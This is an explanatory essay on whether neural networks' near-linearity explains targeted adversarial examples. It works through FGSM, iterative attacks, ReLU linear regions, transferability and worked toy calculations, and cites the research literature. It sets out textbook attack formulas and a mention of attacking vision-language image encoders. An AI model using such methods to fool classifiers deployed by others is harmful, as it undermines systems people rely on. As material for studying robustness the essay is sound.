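# Whether local linearity explains targeted adversarial examples

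## Adversarial examples, targets and linear approximation

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately changed slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. The usual illustration is a photograph. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) show a picture of a pig that a neural network classifies as an airliner after an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to see. Similar attacks work on recorded speech, text and malware, although what counts as a slight change differs in each case.

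Adversarial examples are older than modern neural networks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early adversarial attacks to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and to 2004, when two groups showed that the simple linear classifiers in spam filters had adversarial examples. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli point out that later researchers kept rediscovering results from this earlier work. The problem became famous when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found the same weakness in deep image networks with excellent test scores, and nobody has removed it since. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes an attack on current models that process images and text together, in which the attacker needs to work only on the image encoder.

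Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist. One well-known explanation, from 2014, is that networks behave almost linearly near their inputs. To evaluate it, we need a little mathematics, starting with what a classifier computes.

### From input values to a loss

A classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a list of scores. For an image, the numbers are the brightnesses of the pixels, usually on a scale from 0 to 1; for a recording, they are successive samples of the sound wave. The network passes the list through its layers and produces one score for each class. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the class with the highest logit is the model's answer. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p, by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

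pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

A toy classifier illustrates these ideas. It has two input values, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, cat and dog. The cat logit is 4x₁ and the dog logit is 2x₂. At the input (0.5, 0.5), the logits are 2 and 1, so softmax gives the cat a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73, and the dog 0.27.

A loss measures how far the model's output is from a given answer. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that answer. The same model at the same input can therefore have different losses for different answers. In the toy case, the loss is 0.313 for "cat" and 1.313 for "dog".

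Training lowers the loss for the correct answers by adjusting the network's weights while the inputs stay fixed. As Mądry and colleagues describe it, an attacker does the reverse, changing the input while the weights stay fixed. The attacks below assume an attacker who knows the whole network and can compute anything from it.

### The gradient and the linear prediction

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written g, has one entry for each input value. Each entry is the rate at which the loss changes when that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. A single backward pass through the network computes all the entries, even for an image with a hundred thousand values.

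If L(x) is the loss at input x, and d is a small change to x, the gradient yields a forecast of the new loss:

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g·d

Here g·d is the sum of each gradient entry times the corresponding entry of d. This first-order approximation, or linear prediction, treats the loss as if its slope at x held everywhere.

For the toy classifier at (0.5, 0.5), the gradient of the cat loss is −0.269 × (4, −2), or about (−1.08, 0.54), where 0.269 is the probability of "dog". Increasing x₁ therefore lowers the cat loss, and increasing x₂ raises it. If an attacker lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the same amount ε, the linear approximation predicts a loss of 0.313 + 1.61ε, and the true loss is also easy to compute.

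| Change to each value (ε) | Linear prediction of the cat loss | True cat loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.329 | 0.330 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.513 |
| 0.5 | 1.120 | 2.127 |

At ε = 0.01 the linear forecast of the loss is nearly perfect, but at ε = 0.5 it accounts for less than half of the true rise. This classifier's logits are exactly linear in the input by construction, so all of the curvature comes from the softmax and the logarithm. The loss can therefore be nonlinear in the input even when the logits are linear.

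### How far, and towards which answer

The size of a change d is commonly measured by one of two norms. The maximum norm, ‖d‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any single input value. The Euclidean norm, ‖d‖₂, is the straight-line distance, computed as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack distance is the size, in one of these norms, of the change between an input and its adversarial example.

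The maximum norm and the Euclidean norm can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the example of one greyscale pixel that goes from fully off to fully on, a change of size 1 in both norms. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Shifting every one of them by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, gives a maximum norm of 0.004 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.5. This change is much smaller than the single-pixel change in the maximum norm but larger in the Euclidean norm, so an attack distance means little unless the norm is known. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

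Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a specific wrong output that the attacker chose beforehand. The difference can matter a lot to an attacker. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, remark that an attacker gains little by making a speech recogniser transcribe "test sentence" as "test sentense"; the useful attack makes it transcribe the speech as a phrase the attacker chose.

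Some targets are easier to reach than others, so the measured attack distance depends on the choice of target. Carlini and Wagner (2016) therefore reported results separately for a random target, the easiest wrong class and the hardest wrong class. They also observed that running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result is a slow way to perform an untargeted attack.

### The fast gradient sign method

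The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), relies entirely on the linear prediction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced it. The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry (+1 or −1), and moves every input value by the same amount ε.

It comes in two forms, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, set side by side. The untargeted form raises the loss for the true answer:

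x′ = x + ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss for the true answer.

The targeted form lowers the loss for the target:

x′ = x − ε·sign(g), where g is the gradient of the loss for the target.

With only two classes, the targeted and untargeted steps are the same, because lowering the probability of "cat" raises the probability of "dog". With three or more classes, the steps can differ, because the untargeted formula specifies only which class the input should move away from, not which one it should reach.

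If the loss is linear, keeping only the sign of each gradient entry gives the best possible change under a maximum-norm budget. A change d alters a linear loss by exactly g·d, the sum of the terms gᵢdᵢ. A budget of ε lets each dᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε, independently of the rest, so each term can be maximized separately. The largest value of gᵢdᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, reached when dᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best change is therefore d = ε·sign(g), which raises the loss by ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. Reversing every sign gives the largest possible fall, which is the targeted form. In the toy example, the |gᵢ| are about 1.08 and 0.54, and their sum before rounding is about 1.61, which is the slope in the linear prediction above.

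The result depends on the norm. If the budget limits Euclidean distance instead, changing one entry more leaves less of the budget for the others. The best step for a linear loss then follows the gradient itself, and the sign step is generally not optimal. Each entry changes in proportion to its gradient, so in the toy classifier x₁ moves twice as far as x₂.

FGSM does not need a strictly linear loss. Goodfellow and colleagues note that it is exact for logistic regression, a two-class model with a linear score, and the toy classifier is a model of this kind. Its loss is curved, and the forecast in the table was off by a factor of two. But the loss depends only on the gap between the two logits, and the sign step closes that gap as fast as the budget allows at every ε. A linear prediction can therefore misjudge how much the loss will change and still give the best direction, which is mostly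 what an attacker cares about.

### Taking many steps

For a deep network there is no such guarantee. The gradient at x gives the slope only at x, and according to Mądry and colleagues, FGSM works only to the extent that local information predicts the model's behaviour in the surrounding neighbourhood. An iterative attack relies on this much less because it takes a small step, computes a new gradient at the new point, and repeats. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018) describes the procedure as following a non-linear loss through a series of short linear moves instead of one long one.

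In the version that Kurakin and colleagues used on photographs, each step changed every pixel value by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. After each step, the attack clipped the image so that no pixel value differed from its original by more than ε. With ε = 16, the attack took 20 steps.

If the loss were linear, the gradient would be the same at every point, so every small step would go in the same direction and the image would end up where a single FGSM step of size ε would have put it. Any advantage that iteration has over a single step therefore comes from the gradient changing along the way.

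On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, repeated small steps caused many more errors than a single step. Kurakin and colleagues report that one untargeted FGSM step produced error rates of about 63 to 69 per cent for values of ε from 2 to 32. Repeated small steps towards the class that the network considered least likely produced misclassification in more than 99 per cent of cases, counting any wrong answer and not only the target class. The one-step error rate also hardly changed as ε grew sixteenfold, which is hard to reconcile with linear logits. If the logits were linear, a correctly classified image that one step had tipped into a wrong class would stay wrong under a longer step in the same direction, and one would expect most of the surviving images to become misclassified too.

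Szegedy and colleagues also used an iterative method, in this case a targeted one, when they discovered adversarial examples in 2013. They picked a wrong class and searched for the image that minimised a weighted sum of the squared Euclidean distance from the original and the loss for the chosen class, while keeping all pixels in their legal range. They used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its gradients at successive points, and varied the weight to find the smallest change that worked. The results included pictures of assorted objects that AlexNet, the leading image network of the period, all labelled "ostrich". The method worked reliably, but because it used many gradients, we can't tell from these results whether one would have been enough.

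### Why ReLU networks are linear in pieces

Most image networks in this literature consist largely of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is on and outputs that result unchanged. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero.

While the same units in a ReLU network stay on and the rest stay off, each layer only multiplies by weights and adds constants, so the logits are an affine function of the input (a linear function plus a constant). That function holds as the input changes, until a unit switches on or off. The slope then changes, but the logits do not jump, because the unit's sum is zero at the point where it switches. The logits are therefore a continuous, piecewise affine function of the input.

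Each flat piece corresponds to a linear region, a set of inputs on which the network is exactly one affine function. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) gives the now standard definition, in which every region corresponds to one on-off pattern of the hidden units. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out the affine function and show that the region is an intersection of half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. The construction covers convolutional layers, skip connections, and average and max pooling, so it applies to most image classifiers of that time. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) calls listing all the regions of a real network wildly impractical.

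A network with one input and two units shows how the linear prediction can fail when the input crosses into another linear region. Let f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1). The slope is 1 between 0 and 1, where only the first unit is on, and −1 beyond 1, where both are on. A linear prediction from x = 0.5 is exact up to x = 1, but at x = 2 it gives 2, while the true value is 0. The linear prediction of the logits is therefore exact within a region but has no guaranteed accuracy outside it. Piecewise linearity alone does not determine how large the regions are or how sharply the slope changes between them.

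### The early guess and the question

Researchers first suspected that adversarial examples were caused by extreme non-linearity. Szegedy and colleagues described networks as highly non-linear and their input-output mappings as discontinuous to a significant extent. (A ReLU network is continuous, so "discontinuous" here has to mean something like "very steep".) They also described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling near an input would rarely hit. But their own results fit this explanation poorly, since they had fooled linear classifiers too. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that the cause is too much linearity.

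Does the gradient at the original input contain enough information to find a targeted adversarial example? If the linear approximation holds out to the attack distance, that one gradient gives an attacker nearly all the information needed, and computing new gradients along the way should add little. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner studied targeted attacks on speech recognition and concluded that local linearity alone was not sufficient.

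## The argument that linearity causes adversarial examples

The argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made in 2014 for blaming linearity has three premises:

1. If a score is a weighted sum of many inputs, tiny changes to all the inputs can add up to a large change in the score.
2. Trained neural networks are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen to them.
3. A single step based on the gradient at the original input should therefore fool them.

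The claim about weighted sums is arithmetic, while the claims about networks need experiments.

### How small changes add up

Take a linear score w·x with n inputs, none of which may change by more than ε. As with FGSM, the best change is ε·sign(w), which raises the score by ε times the sum of all the |wᵢ|. If m is the average size of a weight, that sum is mn, so:

largest change in the score = εmn

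The maximum norm of this change is ε no matter how many inputs there are, but its effect grows with n.

For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. If the average weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255, εmn is about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of a two-class classifier, a fall of 5.9 lowers a class's probability from 95 per cent to 5 per cent.

A change of the same size with random signs does almost nothing. Its 150,528 small contributions mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about εm√n, or 0.015. The aligned change is therefore √n, or about 388, times as effective. (This assumes that all the weights have the same size. If they follow a bell curve, the ratio is about 310.)

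Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a sensible classifier should ignore changes smaller than the precision of its inputs, but a linear classifier can't do this when the changes align with its weights. They demonstrated this with logistic regression on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their classifier separated 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent, which FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised to 99 per cent. This ε is far larger than 1/255, the precision of the pixel values, but an MNIST image has only 784 inputs over which small changes can add up. People can still read the altered digits because most pixels are either ink or blank.

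The effect, εmn, is proportional to n only if the average weight size m stays the same as n grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that standard initialisation makes weights smaller when a unit has more inputs, with a typical size proportional to 1/√n. If the size is exactly 1/√n, εmn becomes ε√n. In the example above, the weights would then be about 0.0026 instead of 0.01, and the aligned change would move the score by 1.5 instead of 5.9. That is still a large change, because the score's typical size at initialisation is at most 1 when pixel values run from 0 to 1.

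Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for a wide class of ReLU networks at initialisation. They then tested it on trained networks by enlarging the colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side. The sum of the gradient's absolute entries, which determines the linear prediction for FGSM, still grew like √n after training. Strong enough adversarial training removed the trend, so a large input does not by itself make a network vulnerable.

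In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank high-resolution photographs, rather than enlarging small ones by copying pixels, which adds no detail. They trained separate networks at each resolution and measured the mean squared change per pixel that an iterative attack needed to fool a network on 90 per cent of the images. On photographs of vegetable seeds, the required change fell about thirtyfold between 64 and 400 pixels per side for an adversarially trained EfficientNet, but only about fourfold for an EfficientNet that received JPEG-compressed images.

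These figures allow a rough check of the two growth rates. The number of inputs rises 39-fold between the two resolutions, so the squared change needed should fall 39-fold if the effect of a fixed change per pixel grows like √n, and about 1,500-fold if it grows like n. The measurements are much closer to the √n prediction, though the drop in the JPEG result is well below 39-fold. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks produces the trend.

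### When a linear classifier has an adversarial example

The formula gives the distance that a score can move, but whether the answer changes also depends on how far the score is from the boundary. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give an exact condition for two classes. Under a maximum-norm budget, a change that flips the answer exists if and only if

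ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) ≥ |w·x|

The left side is εmn again. For other norms, a different measure of the size of w replaces the sum.

Some of these changes also alter the correct answer. Suppose the true class of an input depends on a score w*·x, where w* is the ideal set of weights. An attack that pushes the input along w* may move it into the other class, in which case the classifier should change its answer. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore study "consistent attacks", which leave the true score unchanged. Such an attack can only exploit w⊥, the part of w perpendicular to w*. With a Euclidean budget ε, it exists if and only if ε‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|.

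For random Gaussian inputs, they also derive the probability that a consistent attack exists. Suppose a typical input has length 1, the attacker may move it by 0.1, and the learned weights have a correlation of 0.5 with the ideal ones. The probability is then 22 per cent with 10 input values, 61 per cent with 100 and 99 per cent with 1,000. With a correlation of 0.9, the probability for 1,000 input values is still 83 per cent. In this model, the probability approaches 100 per cent as the number of input values grows unless the correlation is perfect, which it generally isn't after training on limited data.

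So linearity and high dimension produce adversarial examples that preserve the true answer only if the classifier also puts weight on directions that are irrelevant to that answer. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) recounts an earlier, related objection by Tanay and Griffin that one can build linear classifiers that are not sensitive to adversarial examples.

### From linear models to networks

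Goodfellow and colleagues expect a deep network to behave like a weighted sum mainly because engineers design networks to be nearly linear, which makes them easier to train. ReLU units are linear whenever they are on. Maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, are linear until a different sum becomes the largest. Even with sigmoid units, which have a curved response, engineers tune the network so that the units operate mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve.

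If networks are this linear, FGSM should work on them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on three kinds of model, counting any wrong answer as a success.

| Model | Data | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

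Softmax regression has linear logits, so its 99.9 per cent error rate supports only the claim that small input changes add up. The maxout results support the prediction that one step fools a network, but they are only indirect evidence that the networks are nearly linear, because an error rate doesn't measure how the logits changed between the start and end of the step.

A comparison with random noise fits this argument well. Training a maxout network on FGSM examples cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped: the error rate was 86.2 per cent with one kind of noise and 90.4 per cent with another. Random changes mostly cancel in the score, so the network learns little from them.

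Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the rival idea that each network makes its own odd mistakes, which averaging several networks would remove. Twelve maxout networks voting together still had an error rate of 91.1 per cent when the attack was designed against the whole group, and 87.9 per cent when it was designed against only one member.

The argument also has mathematical support. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example for most two-layer networks with random weights. They scale the input, which has d dimensions, to length √d. The output and the length of the gradient are then both around 1, and the gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d. A step of modest constant length therefore flips the sign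 of the output, although it is only about 1/√d as long as the input. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends this kind of result to a broader class of activation functions.

Bubeck and colleagues present their theorem as confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. For random networks the confirmation is very strong, since the proof shows that the function is nearly linear at the relevant distance. But the theorem does not cover trained networks, because training changes the weights.

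*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports an attempt to vary the linearity of small ReLU networks by training them on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Under FGSM, the accuracy results did not show that linearity caused the errors, although the networks' confidence in their answers varied clearly with weight decay. The test is weak because smaller weights make a function less steep but not necessarily less linear.

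### Following the logits along the attack

In the earliest path test in this line of work, Goodfellow and colleagues moved one MNIST image, a handwritten 4, forwards and backwards along its FGSM direction. At each value of ε, they recorded all ten logits of an ordinarily trained maxout network.

The logits were "conspicuously piecewise linear" in ε, and the wrong answers stayed the same over wide ranges of ε. The adversarial examples therefore filled a continuous stretch, and an attacker only had to move far enough in the right direction. This is good evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny isolated pockets.

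The plot is weaker evidence on whether one gradient predicts the logits. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so its logits are piecewise linear along every straight line. How well one gradient predicts them depends on how often and how sharply the slope changes before the network's answer does, which Goodfellow and colleagues didn't measure. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that the line to an FGSM example crosses many linear regions. The plot also covers only one digit, in the direction the attack computed from the gradient at the starting point. A targeted example found through many steps may lie in a different direction.

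*A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces later plots made from many randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Each plot shows the class the network predicts at each point on a small plane, with the gradient direction along one axis and a random direction along the other. The boundaries between classes look nearly straight, which supports the linear account beyond one digit. But a boundary only marks where two logits are equal, so it can be straight even if the logits change at an uneven rate on either side.

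The linearity argument fits ImageNet results less well. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) searched along the gradient direction for the smallest change that fooled two networks at once. They had to search in small steps because the successful changes could fall into several separate intervals. This could not happen if the logits were linear, because a class that stopped having the highest logit could not regain it further along the line.

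### Why different models make the same mistakes

An adversarial example made for one model often fools others, and the others often give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues thought linearity could explain this too, because networks trained on the same task would all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data and so share its weaknesses.

To test this, they made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and ran softmax regression and a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network on them. An RBF unit responds strongly only when the input is close to a stored centre, so it is far from linear. When softmax regression and the maxout network were both wrong, they gave the same answer 84.6 per cent of the time. When the RBF network and the maxout network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3 per cent of the time.

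The difference is in the direction the linear account predicts, and it supports the claim that the maxout network behaves partly like a linear model. But 54.3 per cent is still high for a model that is supposed to be very non-linear, since an RBF network choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would have agreed about 11 per cent of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network has a strong linear component. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so any model trained on them tends to confuse the same pairs. Goodfellow and colleagues claim only that linearity accounts for a significant proportion of the shared mistakes.

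Liu and colleagues doubt that the explanation carries over to ImageNet. They compared the gradients of five large networks on the same images and found them almost at right angles to one another. If all five networks resembled the same linear classifier, one would expect their gradients to point in similar directions.

I think this objection is weaker than it looks, however, because in high dimensions a small overlap goes a long way.

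If the cosine of the angle between two models' gradients is 0.05, a step along one gradient moves the other model's score, to first order, about 0.05 × √n times as far as a random step of the same length, where n is the number of values in the image. For an image with 150,528 values, that is about 19 times. Examples should then transfer only when the change is fairly large, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues saw. Changes averaging less than 2 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale fooled the network they were made for but transferred poorly. When the changes averaged around 23, between 61 and 95 per cent of the images fooled each of the other networks.

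*Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) supports the argument more directly. Removing the ReLU units from the later layers of a network made it more linear, and attacks built on the modified network fooled other networks more often. The paper calls the linear hypothesis "partially verified" on this basis.

### Are non-linear models safer?

If linearity causes adversarial examples, strongly non-linear models should resist them. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a shallow RBF network using FGSM with ε = 0.25. The network misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered MNIST digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on unaltered digits. They call RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that the networks have low confidence when fooled.

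This result supports a link between linearity and *confident* mistakes, because a linear score keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data, while an RBF unit's response fades. The result does not show that non-linear models avoid adversarial examples, since the RBF network still failed on more than half of the images by the ordinary definition. FGSM relies on the linear prediction, so it may understate how vulnerable a very non-linear model is to an iterative attack.

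Goodfellow and colleagues also tested the models on random noise, which contains no digit, and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above one half. The maxout network made this error on 98.35 per cent of the noise images, softmax regression on 59.8 per cent and the RBF network on none. A simple version of the linear account does not easily explain this ordering, because the deep network made more errors than softmax regression, whose logits are exactly linear.

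Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that models that resist attacks are harder to train. They tried deeper RBF networks and other models with quadratic units, but every model non-linear enough to resist attacks had a high error rate even on its training data.

### What a successful single step shows

The main evidence for the linear account is that one gradient step fools networks, but a step can do this even when the linear prediction is badly wrong. Suppose the correct class leads its nearest rival by 2, and the linear prediction is that a step will reduce this lead by 20. If the step reduces it by only 3, the network's answer still changes. The prediction had the right sign but was almost seven times too large, and the error rate would be the same if it had been exactly right.

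Something similar seems to happen on ImageNet, where the FGSM error rate barely changes between ε = 2 and ε = 32. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested values of ε up to 128 on all 50,000 validation images. Even the smallest changes halved the network's accuracy, but it fell to almost zero only as ε approached 128, where the noise makes the images unrecognisable even to people. The gradient evidently predicted the effect of a small step well, but not the effect of a step ten times as long.

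Simon-Gabriel and colleagues have better evidence that the size of gradients matters. They trained many CIFAR-10 networks with different defences and attacked them iteratively, changing each pixel by at most 0.5 per cent of its range. A network's vulnerability depended almost entirely on the average size of its gradients, whichever defence had produced them. Penalising large gradients during training also protected networks against iterative attacks, which don't rely on a single linear prediction. These results are strong evidence that large gradients cause much of the vulnerability at that small distance, but they compare averages across networks and don't show how accurate the linear prediction is for a particular image.

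Adversarial examples remain even when a single-step attack stops working. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step adversarial examples. With ε = 16, it classified 73.9 per cent of images correctly under a one-step attack, close to its 77.6 per cent on unaltered images. Under an iterative attack with the same ε, a network trained in this way classified only 1.5 per cent correctly. Nearly every image still had an adversarial example within the same distance, but a single gradient step was no longer enough to find it.

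## What "locally linear" can mean, and at what distance

Whether the ImageNet results of Kurakin and colleagues count against the linear account depends on what "locally linear" means. Researchers use the phrase for at least four claims about an input x and its adversarial example.

| Claim | What one would see along the straight line between them | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| One region: both points lie in the same linear region | Every unit stays on or stays off | One unit in a different state at the far end |
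| Accurate prediction: the linear prediction of a given output holds, to a stated tolerance, at the attack distance | The output stays close to its tangent at x | A gap larger than the tolerance |
| Steady gradient: the gradient keeps nearly the same direction | A cosine near 1 between the gradient at each point and the gradient at x | A cosine well below 1 |
| Flat boundary: the surface where the answer changes is nearly a plane | One crossing, in line with the crossings on neighbouring lines | A class that loses first place and regains it, or crossings that don't line up |

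### Counting regions is not enough

The one-region claim is the strongest, since a ReLU network is exactly linear within a region. It is also easy to check by comparing the on-off states of the ReLUs at the input and the adversarial example. If the states match, both points lie in the same region, and so does the line between them, because each region is an intersection of half-spaces. All the logits share the same regions, as the definition in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) makes explicit. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) describes a way to compute the exact Euclidean distance from an input to the edge of its region, and any adversarial example closer than that satisfies the claim.

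Even if the claim fails, though, the network can still be nearly linear along the path. Suppose a path of length 1 passes through 1,000 regions, and the slope of some output along the path is between 0.99 and 1.01 in all of them. The true change in the output and the change predicted from the first slope are then both between 0.99 and 1.01, so the error is at most 0.02. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) makes the same point about image encoders: the gradient changes little between neighbouring regions, so a network can behave linearly across many of them.

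If the slope along a path is 1 up to a distance of 0.1 and 0 after that, the path has only two linear regions, but at distance 1 the linear prediction is 1 and the true change is 0.1. The error depends on how much the slope changes and how early, which the number of regions doesn't measure.

### A prediction needs a tolerance

Suppose a linear approximation predicts that an output will rise by t over a distance t, but the true rise is t − 0.2t². The error, as a share of the predicted rise, is 0.2t. The departure scale is the distance beyond which this error exceeds the tolerance. It is 0.05 for a tolerance of 1 per cent, 0.5 for 10 per cent and 2.5 for 50 per cent. At an attack distance of 1 the error is 20 per cent, so whether the output counts as locally linear depends on the tolerance the researcher chooses.

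*How Local Is Local Enough?* criticises three earlier studies for measuring how features change with distance without specifying a tolerance, so none gives a distance at which the prediction stops being valid. The closest earlier definition it finds is Philipp's, which measures the share of a random change over which the output stays within a factor of two of the prediction.

Whether a network counts as locally linear also depends on which output is measured. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) compares the true class's logit with its linear prediction along the FGSM direction, averaging the squared error up to twice the distance at which the network first makes a mistake. This is a sensible test for an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack also depends on the target's logit, which may be nonlinear even where the true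 class's logit is linear.

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) uses a much stricter measure, γ(ε, x), which is the largest error of the linear prediction of the loss over all changes within the budget ε. For any change δ within the budget, and with g the gradient of the loss,

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |δ·g| + γ(ε, x)

Unlike a plot along a line, the bound covers every direction. The paper searches for the largest error with 50 steps of an iterative attack, which may miss it, so the measured γ may be too low. Because γ is measured on the loss, it also includes the curvature that the softmax adds even when the logits are perfectly linear.

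### When the gradient turns, and when it only changes length

A plot of an output along a line shows only the slope in the direction of travel, so the rest of the gradient can change without affecting the plot. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₁x₂, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) raises the output from 0 to 1, which matches the linear prediction exactly. But the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (1, 3), a turn of about 72 degrees. An attacker who recomputed the gradient at the end would find a direction in which the output rises about three times as fast.

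The linear prediction can also fail when the gradient's direction stays constant. In the toy classifier, the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by s = 4x₁ − 2x₂, which is 1 at the input (0.5, 0.5). If the difference were s³ instead, the boundary would be the same straight line, and the gradient would point the same way at every point before it. But the tangent to s³ at s = 1 has slope 3, so the linear prediction puts the boundary at s = 2/3, when it is actually at s = 0. The attacker has to move in the predicted direction, but three times as far as predicted.

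A single line usually meets the boundary at only one point, so it gives little evidence of whether the boundary is flat. Many lines give a better test. If the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance D, a line that leaves x at 60 degrees to the shortest route should cross at 2D, and crossings at other angles can be checked the same way. One line is enough to rule out flatness if the same class loses first place along it and then regains it. Boundaries certainly bend somewhere. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites a result by Fawzi and colleagues that each class's region is connected but not convex, which linear logits would not allow. Fawzi and colleagues also found that the boundary's curvature helps to distinguish adversarial examples from ordinary inputs, so some of the bending is probably close to the data.

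Steadiness of the gradient guarantees an accurate prediction only if it covers length as well as direction and holds in a whole neighbourhood. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, write the link as an inequality. For any change u,

|f(x + u) − f(x) − u·∇f(x)| ≤ ‖u‖₂ × G

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output f and G is the largest change in the gradient within a distance ‖u‖₂ of x. If the gradient changes by at most 10 per cent of its length, the prediction for a step along the gradient is right to within 10 per cent.

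The guarantee is weaker for other directions, and this matters for targeted attacks. Suppose that u has a cosine of only 0.05 with the gradient at x. The predicted effect is then 5 per cent of what a step of the same length along the gradient would achieve, but the inequality allows an error of 10 per cent of that amount, which is twice the prediction. A network can therefore satisfy the inequality even when the linear prediction is badly wrong for a targeted example that many steps have carried away from the direction of the starting gradient.

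### Three scales

Bubeck and colleagues classify distances by their size relative to the input, which they scale to length √d (388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels). Distances comparable with √d are macroscopic, and the network's output may vary in very complicated ways over them. Distances much smaller than √d are mesoscopic, or intermediate. ReLU networks also have a microscopic scale, well below 1.

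Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, describe the microscopic scale as the one at which no ReLU unit switches and the network is exactly linear. This scale complicates the proof by Bubeck and colleagues, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches, however short the step. They handle these jumps separately, by bounding how many units can switch in a tiny move.

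The claim about the intermediate scale is

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x + δ)‖ = o(‖∇f(x)‖) for every δ with ‖δ‖ = o(√d)

The symbol o(·) means "vanishingly small compared with" as d grows. Over distances that are a vanishing fraction of √d, the gradient changes little in both length and direction, with the total change a vanishing fraction of its own length. The result describes ever larger networks, so it gives no tolerance or distance for any particular one.

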